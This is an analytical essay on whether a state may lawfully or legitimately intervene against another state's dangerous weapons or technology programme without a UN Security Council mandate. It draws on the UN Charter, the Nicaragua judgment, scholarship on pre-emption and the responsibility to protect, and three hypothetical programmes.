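# The legitimacy of intervention against a state's dangerous technology programme without a Security Council mandate

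## The law on force and intervention, and what legitimacy adds to it

In international law and politics, an intervention is coercive interference in what another state is entitled to decide for itself. It may involve force, sabotage or economic pressure. Since 1945 the UN Charter has forbidden states to use force against one another except in self-defence or with the authority of the Security Council, which has fifteen members, five of them with a veto. A Security Council mandate is a resolution under Chapter VII of the Charter that authorises states to use force or obliges them to impose other measures. Often there is no such resolution, and governments have long disputed whether they may act without one. The dispute is hardest to settle when the target is a dangerous technology programme, meaning a state's effort to build a capability that could cause mass death, by intent or by accident.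 Nuclear and biological weapons are the familiar examples, and some writers now add advanced AI.

In a hypothetical case, Norland is building a laboratory complex where its neighbour Estmark believes scientists are engineering a pathogen that could kill millions. Norland has not attacked anyone or announced a plan to. Estmark takes its intelligence to the Security Council and asks for inspections backed by force. Thirteen members vote in favour and one abstains, but a permanent member allied to Norland vetoes the resolution. Estmark's generals say they could destroy the complex in a night. Its treasury would rather cut Norland's banks off from the international financial system, and its secret service offers to sabotage the laboratories' ventilation and make the failure look like an accident. Which of these actions, if any, may Estmark take?

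### What the Charter forbids, and what the Council may order

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bars every member from using or threatening force against another state's territory or political independence. The ban covers a single air raid as well as a war. It also covers threats, so an ultimatum to bomb a state's laboratories raises the same legal problem as bombing them.

The UN Charter promised states collective protection in return for giving up force, and Chapter VII sets out how it works. Under Article 39, the Security Council first determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Article 41 then lets it order measures short of force, such as halting trade, transport and communications or breaking off diplomatic relations. If the Council considers that these measures would be inadequate or have already failed, Article 42 lets it take military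 action. Article 25 binds all members to carry out the Council's decisions. Article 2(7) keeps the UN out of domestic affairs but makes an exception for enforcement under Chapter VII, so a state cannot object to enforcement on the ground that its laboratories are a domestic matter.

Article 39 lets the Council act on a *threat* to the peace, so it need not wait for an attack or for evidence that anyone has planned one. It could lawfully order the raid on Norland that Estmark may not launch alone. The law therefore allows preventive force but reserves the decision to the Council.

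The Security Council can act only if its permanent members let it. Article 27 of the Charter requires nine votes out of fifteen for any decision of substance, including the concurring votes of China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A vote against by any of the five blocks a resolution, but in practice an abstention does not. China abstained in November 1990, when the Council authorised states to reverse Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but not when it votes on measures under Chapter VII. A permanent member can therefore veto any mandate for intervention against itself or a state it chooses to protect.

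In *When, If Ever, May States Deploy Military Force*, the international lawyer Thomas Franck (2001) traced the failure of the UN Charter's collective security scheme to its drafters' mistaken assumptions that the Council would decide quickly and objectively and that states would supply it with standing forces under Article 43. No state ever signed an agreement to supply them. The Council instead authorised coalitions of willing states, first for Korea in 1950, when the Soviet delegate was absent, and later for Kuwait, Somalia and Haiti. In 1997 it endorsed a West African force in Liberia that had begun operating without its permission. A state that acts without a mandate may thus obtain approval afterwards, though it cannot count on it.

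### Non-intervention and the test of coercion

Two of Estmark's three options involve no bombs and fall under the rule of non-intervention. The Charter does not spell out this rule as between states. It rests on customary law, the body of rules that states establish by consistent practice in the belief that it is binding. The leading statement of the rule is in the 1986 judgment of the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, in *Nicaragua v. United States*. The United States had armed and trained the contras, rebels against the Nicaraguan government, had laid mines in Nicaraguan ports, and had cut off trade.

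In paragraph 205 the Court set out a two-part test for prohibited intervention. The act must bear on matters that a state's sovereignty leaves it free to decide, such as its political and economic system or its foreign policy, and it must use coercion to influence those choices. The Court called coercion "the very essence" of prohibited intervention, and said it is especially obvious where a state uses force or backs armed groups. Criticism, persuasion and offers of help, however unwelcome, fall outside the rule.

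Whether a weapons programme passes the first part of the test depends on which limits the state has accepted. When the United States complained that Nicaragua was arming itself to excess, the Court refused to examine the complaint. It held that international law does not limit any state's armaments except as that state accepts, "by treaty or otherwise". Philip Kunig (2008) writes in *Intervention, Prohibition of* that a matter is domestic only while no treaty or customary rule governs it, so each new treaty shrinks the domestic sphere. Norland's laboratories are therefore no longer purely its own affair if it has joined the convention that bans biological weapons. If it is building something that no treaty covers, the rule fully protects it, however frightening the technology is.

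A breach of such a treaty does not make an air raid lawful. The International Court of Justice found that even unlawful force by Nicaragua, short of an armed attack, could justify only proportionate countermeasures by the states that had suffered it. A countermeasure is a non-forcible act that would otherwise be unlawful, which a state takes to make another state stop a breach. Third states had no right to intervene with force.

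The treasury's plan has a better chance under the second part of the test than one might expect. The United States had stopped economic aid to Nicaragua, cut its sugar quota by 90 per cent and, in May 1985, imposed a full trade embargo. The Court said it was "unable to regard" these steps as a breach of non-intervention, although it dealt separately with whether they broke a commercial treaty between the two countries. The Court gave the point barely a sentence, so it remains arguable whether harsher sanctions would be a breach. Kunig counts embargoes and boycotts among the borderline cases. He would look at the motive, the intensity of the pressure, the result, and how the means relate to the aim, but he concedes that almost any economic act by one state now puts some pressure on others.

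Sabotage is harder to defend in law. The Court treated the attacks on Nicaraguan ports and oil installations as both unlawful force and violations of Nicaragua's sovereignty. Secrecy did not help the United States, whose failure to warn shipping of the mines was a further breach. Agents who cross a border to wreck a laboratory violate the sovereignty of the state they enter, even if nobody learns who sent them. If the damage is serious enough, the operation is also a use of force.

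The judges also recalled the Court's 1949 response to Britain's claim that it had a right to sweep Albanian waters for mines to secure evidence. The Court had warned that such a right would be "reserved for the most powerful States". Any answer to Estmark has to address that worry, because few states can destroy a foreign weapons programme.

### Defence, pre-emption and prevention

Without a mandate, the Charter permits force only under Article 51, which preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". How much this allows depends on the timing of the attack. Force against an attack that has begun is self-defence in the ordinary sense. Pre-emptive force responds to an imminent attack, and preventive force responds to a feared future attack that is not imminent. Governments have blurred the last two categories. The 2002 US National Security Strategy used "preemptive"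 for action against dangers that were still developing, and much of the literature on Iraq adopted this usage.

The classic definition of imminence comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was carrying supplies to rebels in Canada. In December 1837 British soldiers crossed the Niagara River into the United States, set the boat on fire and sent it over the falls, and one man died. Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, wrote in 1841 that Britain would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". It would also have to show that its men had done nothing excessive, since the necessity that justifies an act of self-defence also limits it. Lawyers still take these two requirements as the customary standard.

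Lawyers disagree about whether the customary right to use force against an imminent attack survived the UN Charter of 1945. Some, including the British jurist Ian Brownlie, read Article 51 literally and hold that an attack must have occurred, or at least begun. Others, with Derek Bowett as an early spokesman, stress the word "inherent" and argue that the Charter preserved the customary right, which already covered imminent attacks. The drafting records favour Brownlie. As Franck recounts, the American delegation insisted on the phrase about an armed attack. When one delegate asked what would happen if a hostile fleet had set out against an American republic but had not yet fired, Harold Stassen, the delegation's deputy head, replied that under this provision the United States could not attack it, but could send a fleet of its own and wait. The minutes do not settle the question, because they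 record only one delegation's views and, under the rules of treaty interpretation, drafting history matters only when the text is unclear. The International Court of Justice has not settled it either. In the 1986 Nicaragua case, neither side had raised the question of an imminent attack, and the Court expressed no view.

The behaviour of states gives some support to a narrow right of pre-emption. When Israel struck Egypt in 1967, claiming to forestall an attack, UN bodies declined to condemn it. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously called the raid a "clear violation" of the Charter. In *Jus ad Bellum in the Age of WMD Proliferation*, Daniel Joyner (2009) cites the 1981 vote as evidence that states tightly limit the right to use force in anticipation of an attack. He also quotes the legal scholar Christine Gray, who observed that governments rarely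 invoke anticipation, preferring to claim that an armed attack has already happened. She takes their reluctance as a sign that they doubt the doctrine.

There is far less doubt about preventive force, which almost all states and international lawyers hold unlawful without a mandate. Joyner has much sympathy with governments that fear weapons of mass destruction, but he concludes that force against a state that merely possesses or is developing them satisfies neither the text of Article 51 nor Webster's test, and so violates Article 2(4). In 2004 a panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General considered whether new threats required a rewritten Article 51 and concluded that they did not. It said that anyone with a good case for preventive action, and good evidence, should take it to the Council. That advice is little help to Estmark, which has already gone to the Council.

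A minority tries to cover some of these cases by stretching the idea of imminence. Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, has argued that a state may act in its "last window of opportunity", the last point at which it can still defend itself effectively, even if the attack is some way off. On this view, if Norland's laboratories will be deep underground by next month, a state they threaten may strike this month. The US government has come close to this position. Its 2002 national security strategy allowed for action "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack", and the 2006 version presented the same claim as part of the long-standing right of self-defence.

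The window doctrine has some merit, because Webster wrote when an army took days to assemble, and a test based on visible preparations is poorly suited to missiles and pathogens. But careful versions of the doctrine still require an adversary committed to attacking, and the closing window affects only when the defender may act. Estmark has evidence of a capability but none of a decision to use it, so even this generous reading of imminence probably does not cover its raid. Without the requirement of commitment, the doctrine would permit an attack on any rival whose defences are about to improve.

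### Illegal but legitimate

The questions so far have been about legality, which is conformity with the law in force. An act is legitimate if it is justified, and can be accepted as justified, by moral and political standards. Legality and legitimacy usually go together, and the best-known case in which a respected body separated them is Kosovo. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia, without authority from the Security Council, to stop the repression of Kosovo's Albanian population. The United Nations' *Kosovo Commission Briefing* (2000) reports that an independent commission found the intervention illegal, yet legitimate from both a political and a moral point of view. The commission wanted states to narrow the gap between legality and legitimacy soon. It proposed eleven conditions that any humanitarian intervention, including sanctions and embargoes, should meet, and which the General Assembly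 might adopt in a declaration.

Franck reached a similar conclusion from UN practice. He compared how the Security Council and the General Assembly had reacted to a series of unauthorised uses of force, and found that their responses varied with the case. They were silent when Tanzania overthrew Idi Amin in Uganda. India's war for Bangladesh drew a light reprimand, and the UN later admitted the new state as a member. A motion to censure NATO over Kosovo failed by a wide margin. But the Soviet invasion of Hungary, the American occupation of Grenada and Indonesia's seizure of East Timor were condemned. Franck inferred that UN bodies tend to tolerate unauthorised force when it responds to a demonstrably imminent and potentially overwhelming attack, another state's support for insurgents or terrorists, or a humanitarian catastrophe. He likened the Council and the Assembly to juries, which are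 swayed by evidence if they can get it.

Franck admits that the jury of states has made mistakes. For ten years the General Assembly refused to accept the credentials of the government that Vietnam had installed in Cambodia, although the invasion had removed the Khmer Rouge, who were murdering the population. A deeper difficulty is that silence does not always mean approval, since states also keep quiet out of fear, alliance or indifference. The International Court of Justice set a stricter test in 1986, holding that a departure from the rule can help to change the law only if the state claims a new legal right and other states come to share the claim.

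Even if Franck read the record correctly, his reading does little to help Estmark. None of Franck's three categories covers a capability that nobody has yet used or planned to use. The nearest case he mentions is the American naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962, where Washington argued that the Soviet missiles were an immediate threat. In Kosovo, the people NATO meant to protect were already in danger, and outsiders could see it, whereas Estmark's case rests on a forecast drawn from secret intelligence. Extending "illegal but legitimate" from massacres to weapons programmes therefore requires its own argument.

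Many lawyers and governments would refuse to judge legitimacy separately from legality, because they fear that a second standard would weaken the law. If a state can admit that it broke the law and still claim to have acted legitimately, the prohibition on force becomes one consideration among several, and strong states are best placed to discount it. More than 130 developing countries have condemned humanitarian intervention without a mandate, partly for this reason. Other states can also invoke a precedent for their own purposes. In 2003 India's foreign minister said that his country had "a much better case" for pre-emptive action against Pakistan than the United States had in Iraq. Some scholars have taken the reasoning behind a second standard to its conclusion. Joyner proposes that the rules on force should, for the time being, cease to be binding law and serve as politically persuasive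 norms, since powerful states will break them anyway.

Those who defend the distinction reply that rigidity also does harm. In 1999 Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, asked the General Assembly whether a coalition ready to stop the genocide in Rwanda should have stood aside if the Council had delayed. In the same speech he warned that unauthorised interventions set dangerous precedents with no clear rule about who may invoke them. Franck argues that people lose respect for a law that requires a state to do nothing until its destruction has begun.

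Franck's later work suggests how one might keep the rule but temper its effects. In his book *Recourse to Force*, the chapter on illegal but justifiable force is titled *What, eat the cabin boy?*, an allusion to an English case of 1884. Two shipwrecked sailors had killed and eaten the boy to stay alive. The judges convicted them of murder, and the Crown then commuted the death sentence to six months in prison. The lighter sentence did not make such killings lawful. On this model, a state that intervenes without a mandate still breaks the law. It has to explain itself and bear the burden of proof, while others decide how severely to respond.

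The reply is good where emergencies are rare and someone other than the offender passes judgment. For weapons programmes, neither condition is assured. Many states run programmes that some rival fears, so states could often invoke the excuse, and the government that wants to strike usually holds the evidence. Legitimacy can still add something to the law in Estmark's case, but only under tighter conditions than Kosovo required.

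### Two working labels

Debates about dangerous technology often use the claim that a state has lost part of its protection against intervention through what it did or failed to do. The claim has no settled legal name, and "compromised sovereignty" is a working label for it. No court applies compromised sovereignty as such, but it draws on three established ideas: the breach of a treaty and the countermeasures that may follow; the responsibility to protect, the doctrine that a state which fails to shield its population from atrocities may forfeit its immunity; and liability in the ethics of war, by which people lose, through their own conduct, the right not to be harmed in a given way.

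"Preclusive intervention" is also a label, for preventive intervention aimed at the capability itself, to keep a state from ever having it. Most writers just say "preventive", and strategists speak of counterproliferation, which Joyner describes as an effort to use force to preclude particular actors from obtaining such weapons, or to destroy those they have. The narrower term is useful because justifying the destruction of a laboratory requires different evidence from justifying an attack on an army that may one day invade. The term makes no difference to legality, because the law treats preclusive force without a mandate as preventive force.

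Someone judging Estmark's plans, or the attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026, or a proposal to stop another state's advanced AI programme, would have to answer these questions in roughly this order:

1. What does the law in force allow, given the treaties the state has signed and whether any attack is under way or imminent?
2. Has the state lost some of its protection against intervention, and against which kinds?
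3. Can force be justified before anyone has planned an attack?
4. How often have forecasts about such programmes been right, and how often has the programme been a false alarm?
5. How probable must the danger be, considering what a mistake would cost in either direction?
6. Which means would work, and is there a less harmful one that would work as well?
7. Who may decide, if the Security Council does not?

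## Has the state lost its protection against intervention?

Estmark's lawyers can concede that the law forbids a raid on Norland's laboratories and still argue that Norland's conduct has forfeited part of its protection against intervention. If so, a raid might not wrong Norland, much as a householder does not wrong a burglar by pushing him out of the door. Such claims, given the working label "compromised sovereignty", became prominent as arguments about governments that massacre or abandon their own people. Since about 2003 some officials and scholars have extended them to governments that seek weapons of mass destruction, and more recently to states whose conduct could contribute to human extinction.

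### Sovereignty as responsibility

In *Sovereignty as Responsibility* (1996), a book about conflict in Africa, the Sudanese diplomat Francis Deng and several colleagues argue that a government's authority depends on looking after the people it rules, and that other states have a duty to intervene where it fails. They exempt only governments that normally strive to provide just laws, democratic freedoms, respect for basic rights and general welfare. Amitai Etzioni objects in *Defining Down Sovereignty* (2016) that this would leave very few states safe from armed intervention.

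The International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty (ICISS), which the Canadian government set up in response to Kofi Annan's appeals, was more cautious. Its report, *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001), gives each state the primary responsibility to protect its own people, but that responsibility passes to the international community when the state is unwilling or unable to meet it. The commission set two alternative thresholds for military action: large-scale loss of life or large-scale ethnic cleansing, whether "actual or apprehended". The loss of life could result from deliberate state action, neglect, incapacity or the collapse of the state. A government that carelessly let a pathogen loose on its own population might therefore have met the first threshold, although the commission had massacres and civil wars in mind.

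Governments accepted a narrower version at the UN's World Summit in 2005. The text they adopted makes each state responsible for protecting its population from four crimes: genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. If a state is "manifestly failing" to do so and peaceful means are inadequate, the other states declare themselves ready to act collectively, case by case, through the Security Council. Building a weapon or running an unsafe laboratory is not in itself one of the four crimes, and the text does not let anyone use force without the Council. Estmark therefore cannot justify its raid by the responsibility to protect as states have agreed to it. China's ambassador to the UN endorsed the principle for the four crimes in 2006 and warned other governments against expanding it at will.

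The Security Council can authorise force without finding that a state has forfeited its protection against intervention. Under Article 39 of the Charter, a threat to the peace is enough. In March 2011 the Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians in Libya, and in the same resolution it ruled out a foreign occupation force and reaffirmed Libya's sovereignty. The theory of forfeiture makes a practical difference only when a state wants to act without a mandate, and in that case nobody with recognised authority has tested the accusation against the target state.

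### From atrocities to weapons and terrorism

Richard Haass, then director of policy planning at the US State Department, extended the argument to weapons in a lecture at Georgetown University in January 2003, two months before the invasion of Iraq. In *Sovereignty*, Haass (2003) argued that a state can put its immunity at risk by committing atrocities, by supporting terrorists, or by pursuing weapons of mass destruction when it has a record of aggression. In the last case, he thought the state could lose its protection against strikes on the weapons programme itself. Writers call this view conditional or contingent sovereignty.

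The argument that a state loses its protection by committing atrocities is harder to extend to weapons programmes than it looks. A government that slaughters its citizens destroys what justified its authority. A weapons programme mainly threatens foreigners, and a state's obligations to foreigners depend on its agreements and on custom. In 2004 the UN panel that declined to rewrite Article 51 said that sovereignty now obliges a state to protect its own people and to "meet its obligations to the wider international community". But the quoted phrase only refers to obligations that must be found elsewhere.

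A parallel argument, the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, grew out of counterterrorism. Under this doctrine, a state attacked by an armed group may strike the group on another state's territory if the host state will not or cannot stop it. The US Justice Department, in a paper on targeted killing, described such strikes as consistent with sovereignty even without the host government's consent. Other states have often disagreed. The Security Council condemned Israel's raid on the headquarters of the Palestine Liberation Organization in 1985, and the General Assembly condemned the American strikes on Libya in 1986.

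Etzioni wants states to accept the doctrine as a moral norm, though he admits it does not reflect the law as most people understand it. If a country's soldiers crossed a border and terrorised civilians, he says, few people would let them escape a response by returning home, so attackers who take off their uniforms should get no more protection. He argues that the weaker the evidence that a government controls the attackers, the more warning it should get and the more limited the strikes should be. In his view, a government that has lost control of a district gives up only "the relevant part" of its claim to sovereignty.

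The idea that a state loses only part of its protection, matched to a particular failure, improves on talk of outlaw states. But it is of limited use to Estmark because it presupposes an attack that has already happened. Norland is also able to control its laboratories, since it runs them. The doctrine would fit better if a sect were growing the pathogen in a valley that Norland's police could not enter, but even then Estmark would have to explain why it need not wait for an attack.

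Etzioni argues that the world has to settle how low to set the bar for humanitarian intervention and who makes the rules. A 1995 commission declined to draw a line in advance, trusting that "all will know when it has been crossed", an approach he dismisses as vague. He prefers criteria like those of ICISS, with the United Nations deciding when they have been met, and he excludes forcible regime change. No comparable thresholds exist for weapons programmes, and the most ambitious attempt to supply them came in 2004.

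### The duty to prevent

Lee Feinstein of the Council on Foreign Relations and Anne-Marie Slaughter, a dean at Princeton, proposed in *A Duty to Prevent* (2004) that states have a collective duty to stop governments "without internal checks on their power" from acquiring or using weapons of mass destruction. They presented this duty as a corollary of the responsibility to protect and built it on similar premises. They argued that the rules drafted in 1945 were meant for wars between armies and are inadequate for newer dangers, that sovereignty brings responsibilities as well as rights, and that a government that kills people instantly with such weapons causes the same senseless loss of life as one that executes them over years. They also argued that action has to come early because a nuclear programme is far harder to undo than to prevent.

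The duty targets rulers as much as weapons. Feinstein and Slaughter argue that in an open society, opponents at home and abroad can see what the government is doing and resist it, and existing treaties offer a way to abandon the programme when politics changes, as it did in South Africa, Argentina and Brazil. In a closed society, outsiders may learn of the danger too late, and nobody inside can restrain a ruler who turns aggressive or irrational. Feinstein and Slaughter object that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) treats North Korea as if it were Norway. They compare their proposal to gun control, which restricts both dangerous weapons and people with criminal records. The duty would also cover states that sponsor terrorism.

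The duty to prevent would apply when the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons had failed to stop such a government, when the government had cheated on them or withdrawn, or when the rules had a gap. Even then, Feinstein and Slaughter confine it to cases where it can do some good, which to them meant North Korea under Kim Jong Il but not China, even under Mao. In a shorter version, also called *A Duty to Prevent*, Slaughter and Feinstein say more frankly that preventive measures are easier to take against a relatively small country than against a major power. They would like consistency, but not if it means doing nothing.

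Recognising the duty would also "shift the burden of proof from suspicious nations to suspected nations". Feinstein and Slaughter use Iraq as their example. Suppose that in March 2003 the United States had let inspectors blanket the country instead of invading. The inspectors would presumably have found an intention and a capacity to build weapons, but no stocks. Feinstein and Slaughter do not think the inspectors should then have gone home and left the regime alone. In their view, the Council should have singled Iraq out from the beginning, because of Saddam Hussein and his ambitions, and sought to prosecute him for his crimes of the 1980s.

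Most of the proposed measures fall well short of war. They start with diplomacy and inducements fitted to the state's motive, such as security assurances for a state that wants a deterrent, or aid and trade for one that sells technology for hard currency. Next come economic penalties aimed at rulers and their families, and curbs on the money and trade that pay for the programme. States could also bar a suspect state from civilian nuclear projects, intercept shipments, indict leaders, or support non-violent opposition movements. The threat of force helps make inspections work, but states may use force only after trying every alternative that is not plainly futile. They must limit its scale and duration to the minimum needed, have a reasonable chance of success, and take care to spare civilians.

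Slaughter and Feinstein set out a similar order for who may act. The Security Council comes first. If it is paralysed, the regional organisation most affected by the threat should decide, and failing that, another regional body with enough members for serious deliberation, such as NATO. Only after trying these in good faith may states consider a coalition of the willing or unilateral action. Allowing unilateral action is hard to reconcile with their statement that so far-reaching a power should not belong to one nation alone. A state that expects its allies to hesitate can get through the earlier steps in a matter of weeks.

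Evans answered them on 1 April 2004 at the conference of the American Society of International Law, of which Slaughter had been president. In *Uneasy Bedfellows*, Evans (2004) agreed that the NPT is flawed, since a member can develop the essential capacity for a bomb and then leave without serious penalty, and that force must be a last resort. But he had five objections. The first was that a legal system should judge states by what they do, or are demonstrably likely to do, rather than by what they are. The authors denied sorting governments into good and bad, yet their whole case depended on whether a society was closed, with "a practical exception" for those too big to act against.

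Evans's next two objections were about thresholds and proof. He accepted that capacity and intent can together amount to a threat that justifies coercion, but only with credible evidence of both, which was lacking in Iraq. He was even willing to consider self-defence against attacks that are not imminent, provided the threat is real. He proposed that the less imminent the threat and the weaker the evidence, the more multilateral support a state needs before it coerces anyone. He also thought the proposal too quick to accept action without the Council. He argued that regional bodies should have the Council's support, if only after the event, and that few countries outside NATO would welcome NATO as a judge.

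Evans objected most to the proposal's effect on the responsibility to protect, which he feared would be "strangled at birth" if his commission's narrow permission for intervention were linked to Feinstein and Slaughter's broader one. His commission had a gap to fill, because the Charter gives little basis for intervention against atrocities inside a state. Chapter VII already covers threats to other states, and only its scope is disputed. Feinstein and Slaughter had conceded this, since they say that nothing prevents the Council from treating a weapons-seeking dictatorship as a threat to the peace. Their duty therefore adds to the law only the shifted burden of proof and the list of substitutes for the Council, which are its most doubtful parts.

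Instead of the duty, he wanted tougher rules that applied to Norway and North Korea alike: tighter control of nuclear fuel production, stricter export controls, consequences for leaving the NPT, and a treaty to end the production of material for bombs. States that already had nuclear weapons would have to make them less appealing to others by seriously disarming and giving up double standards.

Evans's argument about regimes is the stronger one. The underlying worry about closed societies is that outsiders cannot see what is happening inside them, and a rule about conduct can address that. If every state with certain facilities had to admit inspectors, any state that did so would keep its protection and any that refused would risk losing it, whether it was a democracy or a dictatorship. But his alternative is slower, because such rules take years to negotiate, and the state that others fear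 most may never sign. Feinstein and Slaughter were therefore right to worry about what happens in the meantime.

### Extinction as a ground for limiting sovereignty

Writers on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable collapse, have begun to make the claim in a more general form. *What if states don't listen?*, a 2022 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, observes that most plans for reducing such risks depend on states to enforce them. Efforts so far have gone into explaining the dangers, paying for solutions and giving governments reasons to cooperate. None of this helps when a government understands the dangers and the reasons to cooperate but still refuses.

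The essay imagines three such governments. State X funds dangerous research in biology or artificial intelligence, or shelters the researchers. State Y declines to adopt rules that would reduce the risk. State Z ignores the agreed response when a global crisis has begun. In real life, Indonesia barred its scientists from sharing bird flu samples with foreign laboratories while it had the most human cases in the world, 116 between 2005 and 2007, 81 per cent of them fatal. The writer suggests building on the responsibility to protect, since an atrocity that threatened everyone would weigh more heavily than one inside a single country, and the proposals include a UN investigation unit and a universal declaration against extinction. The essay then answers seven objections:

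| Objection | Reply in *What if states don't listen?* |
|---|---|
| The idea is unworkable. | Studying it commits nobody to campaigning for it, and difficulty is no final objection if the limits prove critical. |
| Great powers will ignore the limits. | They sometimes obey rulings against them: the United States has lost nearly half its cases at the World Trade Organization, and China a third. |
| Strong states will use the limits selectively against poor ones. | Even so, selective justice is no worse than none when extinction is at stake. |
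| The limits will spread into other areas of policy. | Probably true of some biology with civilian uses, less clearly of biological or autonomous weapons. |
| This amounts to world government. | States established human rights and the laws of war without one. |
| States will hide their work. | Existing restrictions have the same effect, and catching a few offenders may deter the others. |
| Cooperation works better. | Recent history suggests otherwise, and every strategy deserves testing. |

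Several of these replies are too quick. A state that loses its immunity may lose its defences, whereas one that loses a trade case pays money or changes a tariff, and stays in the system because it gains from trade. Selective justice is better than none only if the states singled out are guilty and the rest do not respond by arming. Concealment does more harm here than in most fields of regulation, because outsiders' ignorance is a large part of the danger.

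Indonesia objected that foreign companies used shared virus samples to make vaccines it could not afford, and in 2011 the members of the World Health Organization negotiated a scheme that linked the sharing of viruses to access to vaccines. Indonesia's apparent refusal to share samples was partly a bargaining position. Still, the essay's question is fair, and its writer, who comes from a country with bitter experience of American intervention, asks for research on limiting sovereignty and does not claim to have made the full case for it.

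### What a finding of lost protection has to establish

Anyone who claims that Norland has forfeited its sovereignty has to show four things: which duty Norland breached, who is entitled to find that it did, how much protection it lost as a result, and who may act on that loss. An accuser can be right about one of these and wrong about another.

A programme can be dangerous without breaking any rule, so the accuser has to name an obligation that binds this particular state, whether from a treaty, a binding Council resolution or custom, and then say what conduct breached it. Haass's formula and the duty to prevent both make the breach harder to identify, because they mix the conduct complained of (seeking a weapon) with a description of the state (a record of aggression, an unchecked ruler). That description may be good evidence of what the state will do next, but a state does not breach a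 non-proliferation treaty by having a bad government.

Every accused state will deny the breach or claim that its laboratories have a peaceful purpose, such as making vaccines. A finding of breach may come from inspectors, a court, the Security Council or the accuser's own intelligence service, which differ greatly in access and bias. Reversing the burden of proof makes the accuser's task much easier, but it may demand the impossible of the suspect, because a state that opens every building its accuser names still cannot show that there are no others.

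A state can lose its protection by degrees. If it breaches a treaty, it can no longer insist that the subject is purely domestic. It may also lose benefits that came with the bargain, such as help with civilian nuclear power, and may have to put up with countermeasures. Losing protection against sabotage is a further step, and losing protection against bombing is further still. The International Court of Justice distinguished countermeasures from force in this way in the *Nicaragua* case, and a right to take the first does not imply a right to use the second. Whether the scientists, guards and neighbours who would die in a raid have lost any protection of their own is a separate question.

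Even if Norland has lost its immunity from force, that alone does not entitle Estmark to use force against it. A thief sentenced to prison loses his right to liberty, but a neighbour who locks him in a cellar still commits a crime. An intervener needs standing of its own, which might come from a mandate, an injury it has suffered, an agreement the target signed, or an argument that anyone may act in an emergency.

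Most of the legal case against forfeiture concerns this last step. Simon Chesterman's *Just War or Just Peace?* (2000) examines the claim that undemocratic governments lose the protection of the Charter. The American lawyer Michael Reisman had argued in 1990 that sovereignty now belongs to the people. On his view, the United States did not violate Panama's sovereignty when it invaded in 1989 to seize General Noriega, who had annulled an election. Chesterman replies that a regime's illegitimacy does not entitle a foreign state to replace it. Noriega and the United States could both have violated Panama's sovereignty, in different ways.

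Chesterman also draws on how governments behave. They do not generally withhold recognition from undemocratic regimes, and even when they do, nobody seriously argues that the state loses the Charter's protection against force. In 1990 and 1991 much of the world supported the defence of Kuwait, which did not claim to be a democracy. Governments also continue to hold undemocratic states to their treaties, and Chesterman argues that it would be odd for a state to be bound like any other yet lack the most basic protection that others have. This would be even odder in the case of weapons programmes, where the state is often accused of breaking a treaty.

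Lawyers widely regard the ban on force as a peremptory rule, one that states cannot set aside even by agreement. Even enthusiasts for the right to democratic government don't claim that status for it, and Chesterman also asks how an ordinary rule could override a peremptory one. The argument that a breach of the NPT permits bombing faces a similar difficulty. Members may leave that treaty on three months' notice, and a rule that states are free to leave can hardly outrank the ban on force.

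A defender of forfeiture can answer that intervention overrides nothing, because the ban on force never protected states that behave this way. This position is coherent, but it needs support from what states have said and done, and there is little. Chesterman's survey of state practice concerns democracy and atrocities, so it does not settle the question for weapons. But the Security Council's unanimous condemnation of the Osirak raid is also evidence against forfeiture.

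This case can be made without reverence for the state. In her 2009 article *Humanity as the A and Ω of Sovereignty*, the international lawyer Anne Peters argues that sovereignty has its source and purpose in the rights, needs and security of human beings, and no legal value apart from them. Yet she still upholds the principle of non-intervention. If sovereignty exists for the sake of people, then so does the rule that keeps foreign armies out, and the people of Norland still need that rule when their government builds a laboratory.

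### Three programmes

The four steps lead to different answers for different programmes. Suppose first that Norland has joined the convention on biological weapons and is secretly breeding a pathogen as a weapon. Its duty is clear, since the convention forbids members to develop such weapons. A finding of breach would be harder to obtain, because the convention has no inspectorate, and a member that suspects another may complain to the Security Council, where Norland's ally has a veto. If trustworthy evidence emerged, Norland would lose any claim that the matter was its own affair, and other members could cut off scientific cooperation and impose sanctions. States injured by the breach could take countermeasures, though lawyers dispute how far other members could do so. Norland would keep its legal protection against force, so Estmark would have to justify a raid on grounds other than the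 breach.

Velda, a second state, never joined the NPT and is openly enriching uranium for a bomb. India, Israel and Pakistan also stayed outside the treaty, and no general rule limits a state's armaments unless that state has accepted it. Velda has therefore breached no obligation, and the inquiry stops at the first step. The Council could still declare the programme a threat to the peace and order Velda to halt it, which would create a duty that Velda could breach. Feinstein and Slaughter would apply their provision for gaps in the rules to Velda, but a gap means that Velda has no obligation, and a group of states that filled it alone would be legislating for a country that had declined their treaty.

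Comparing Norland with Velda shows that a state that signs a treaty and cheats is more exposed to intervention than one that never signs. A strong doctrine of forfeiture would therefore give governments a reason to stay out of treaties, or to leave before they are caught. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003. Evans's demand that withdrawal carry consequences addresses the incentive to leave, but not the incentive to stay out.

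Kestria, the third, is developing a bacterium for use in industry. It is not seeking a weapon, and no treaty forbids the work, but biologists abroad believe that the organism would kill millions if it escaped. Etzioni notes that international law has long restricted acts inside one state that damage another. This duty is loose, and is usually read as a duty to take reasonable care. Kestria would breach it by running the project recklessly or by hiding it from its neighbours, but not simply by running it. A breach would be hard to prove, because experts may honestly disagree about the danger and no agreed standard of safety exists. At most, Kestria has plausibly lost the right to treat the project as nobody else's business. It owes its neighbours information, consultation and a serious assessment of the risk. If it refused all three, the case for economic pressure would become much stronger.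 Advanced AI, which no global treaty restricts in this way, raises the same difficulty.

A breach does not by itself open the territory to attack in any of the three cases. Kestria has the strongest claim to be left alone, even though its organism might be the most dangerous thing any of the three is making. Anyone who finds that intolerable has a reason to argue from the size of the danger. They can make that argument, which is separate from forfeiture, without claiming that Kestria deserves what happens to it.

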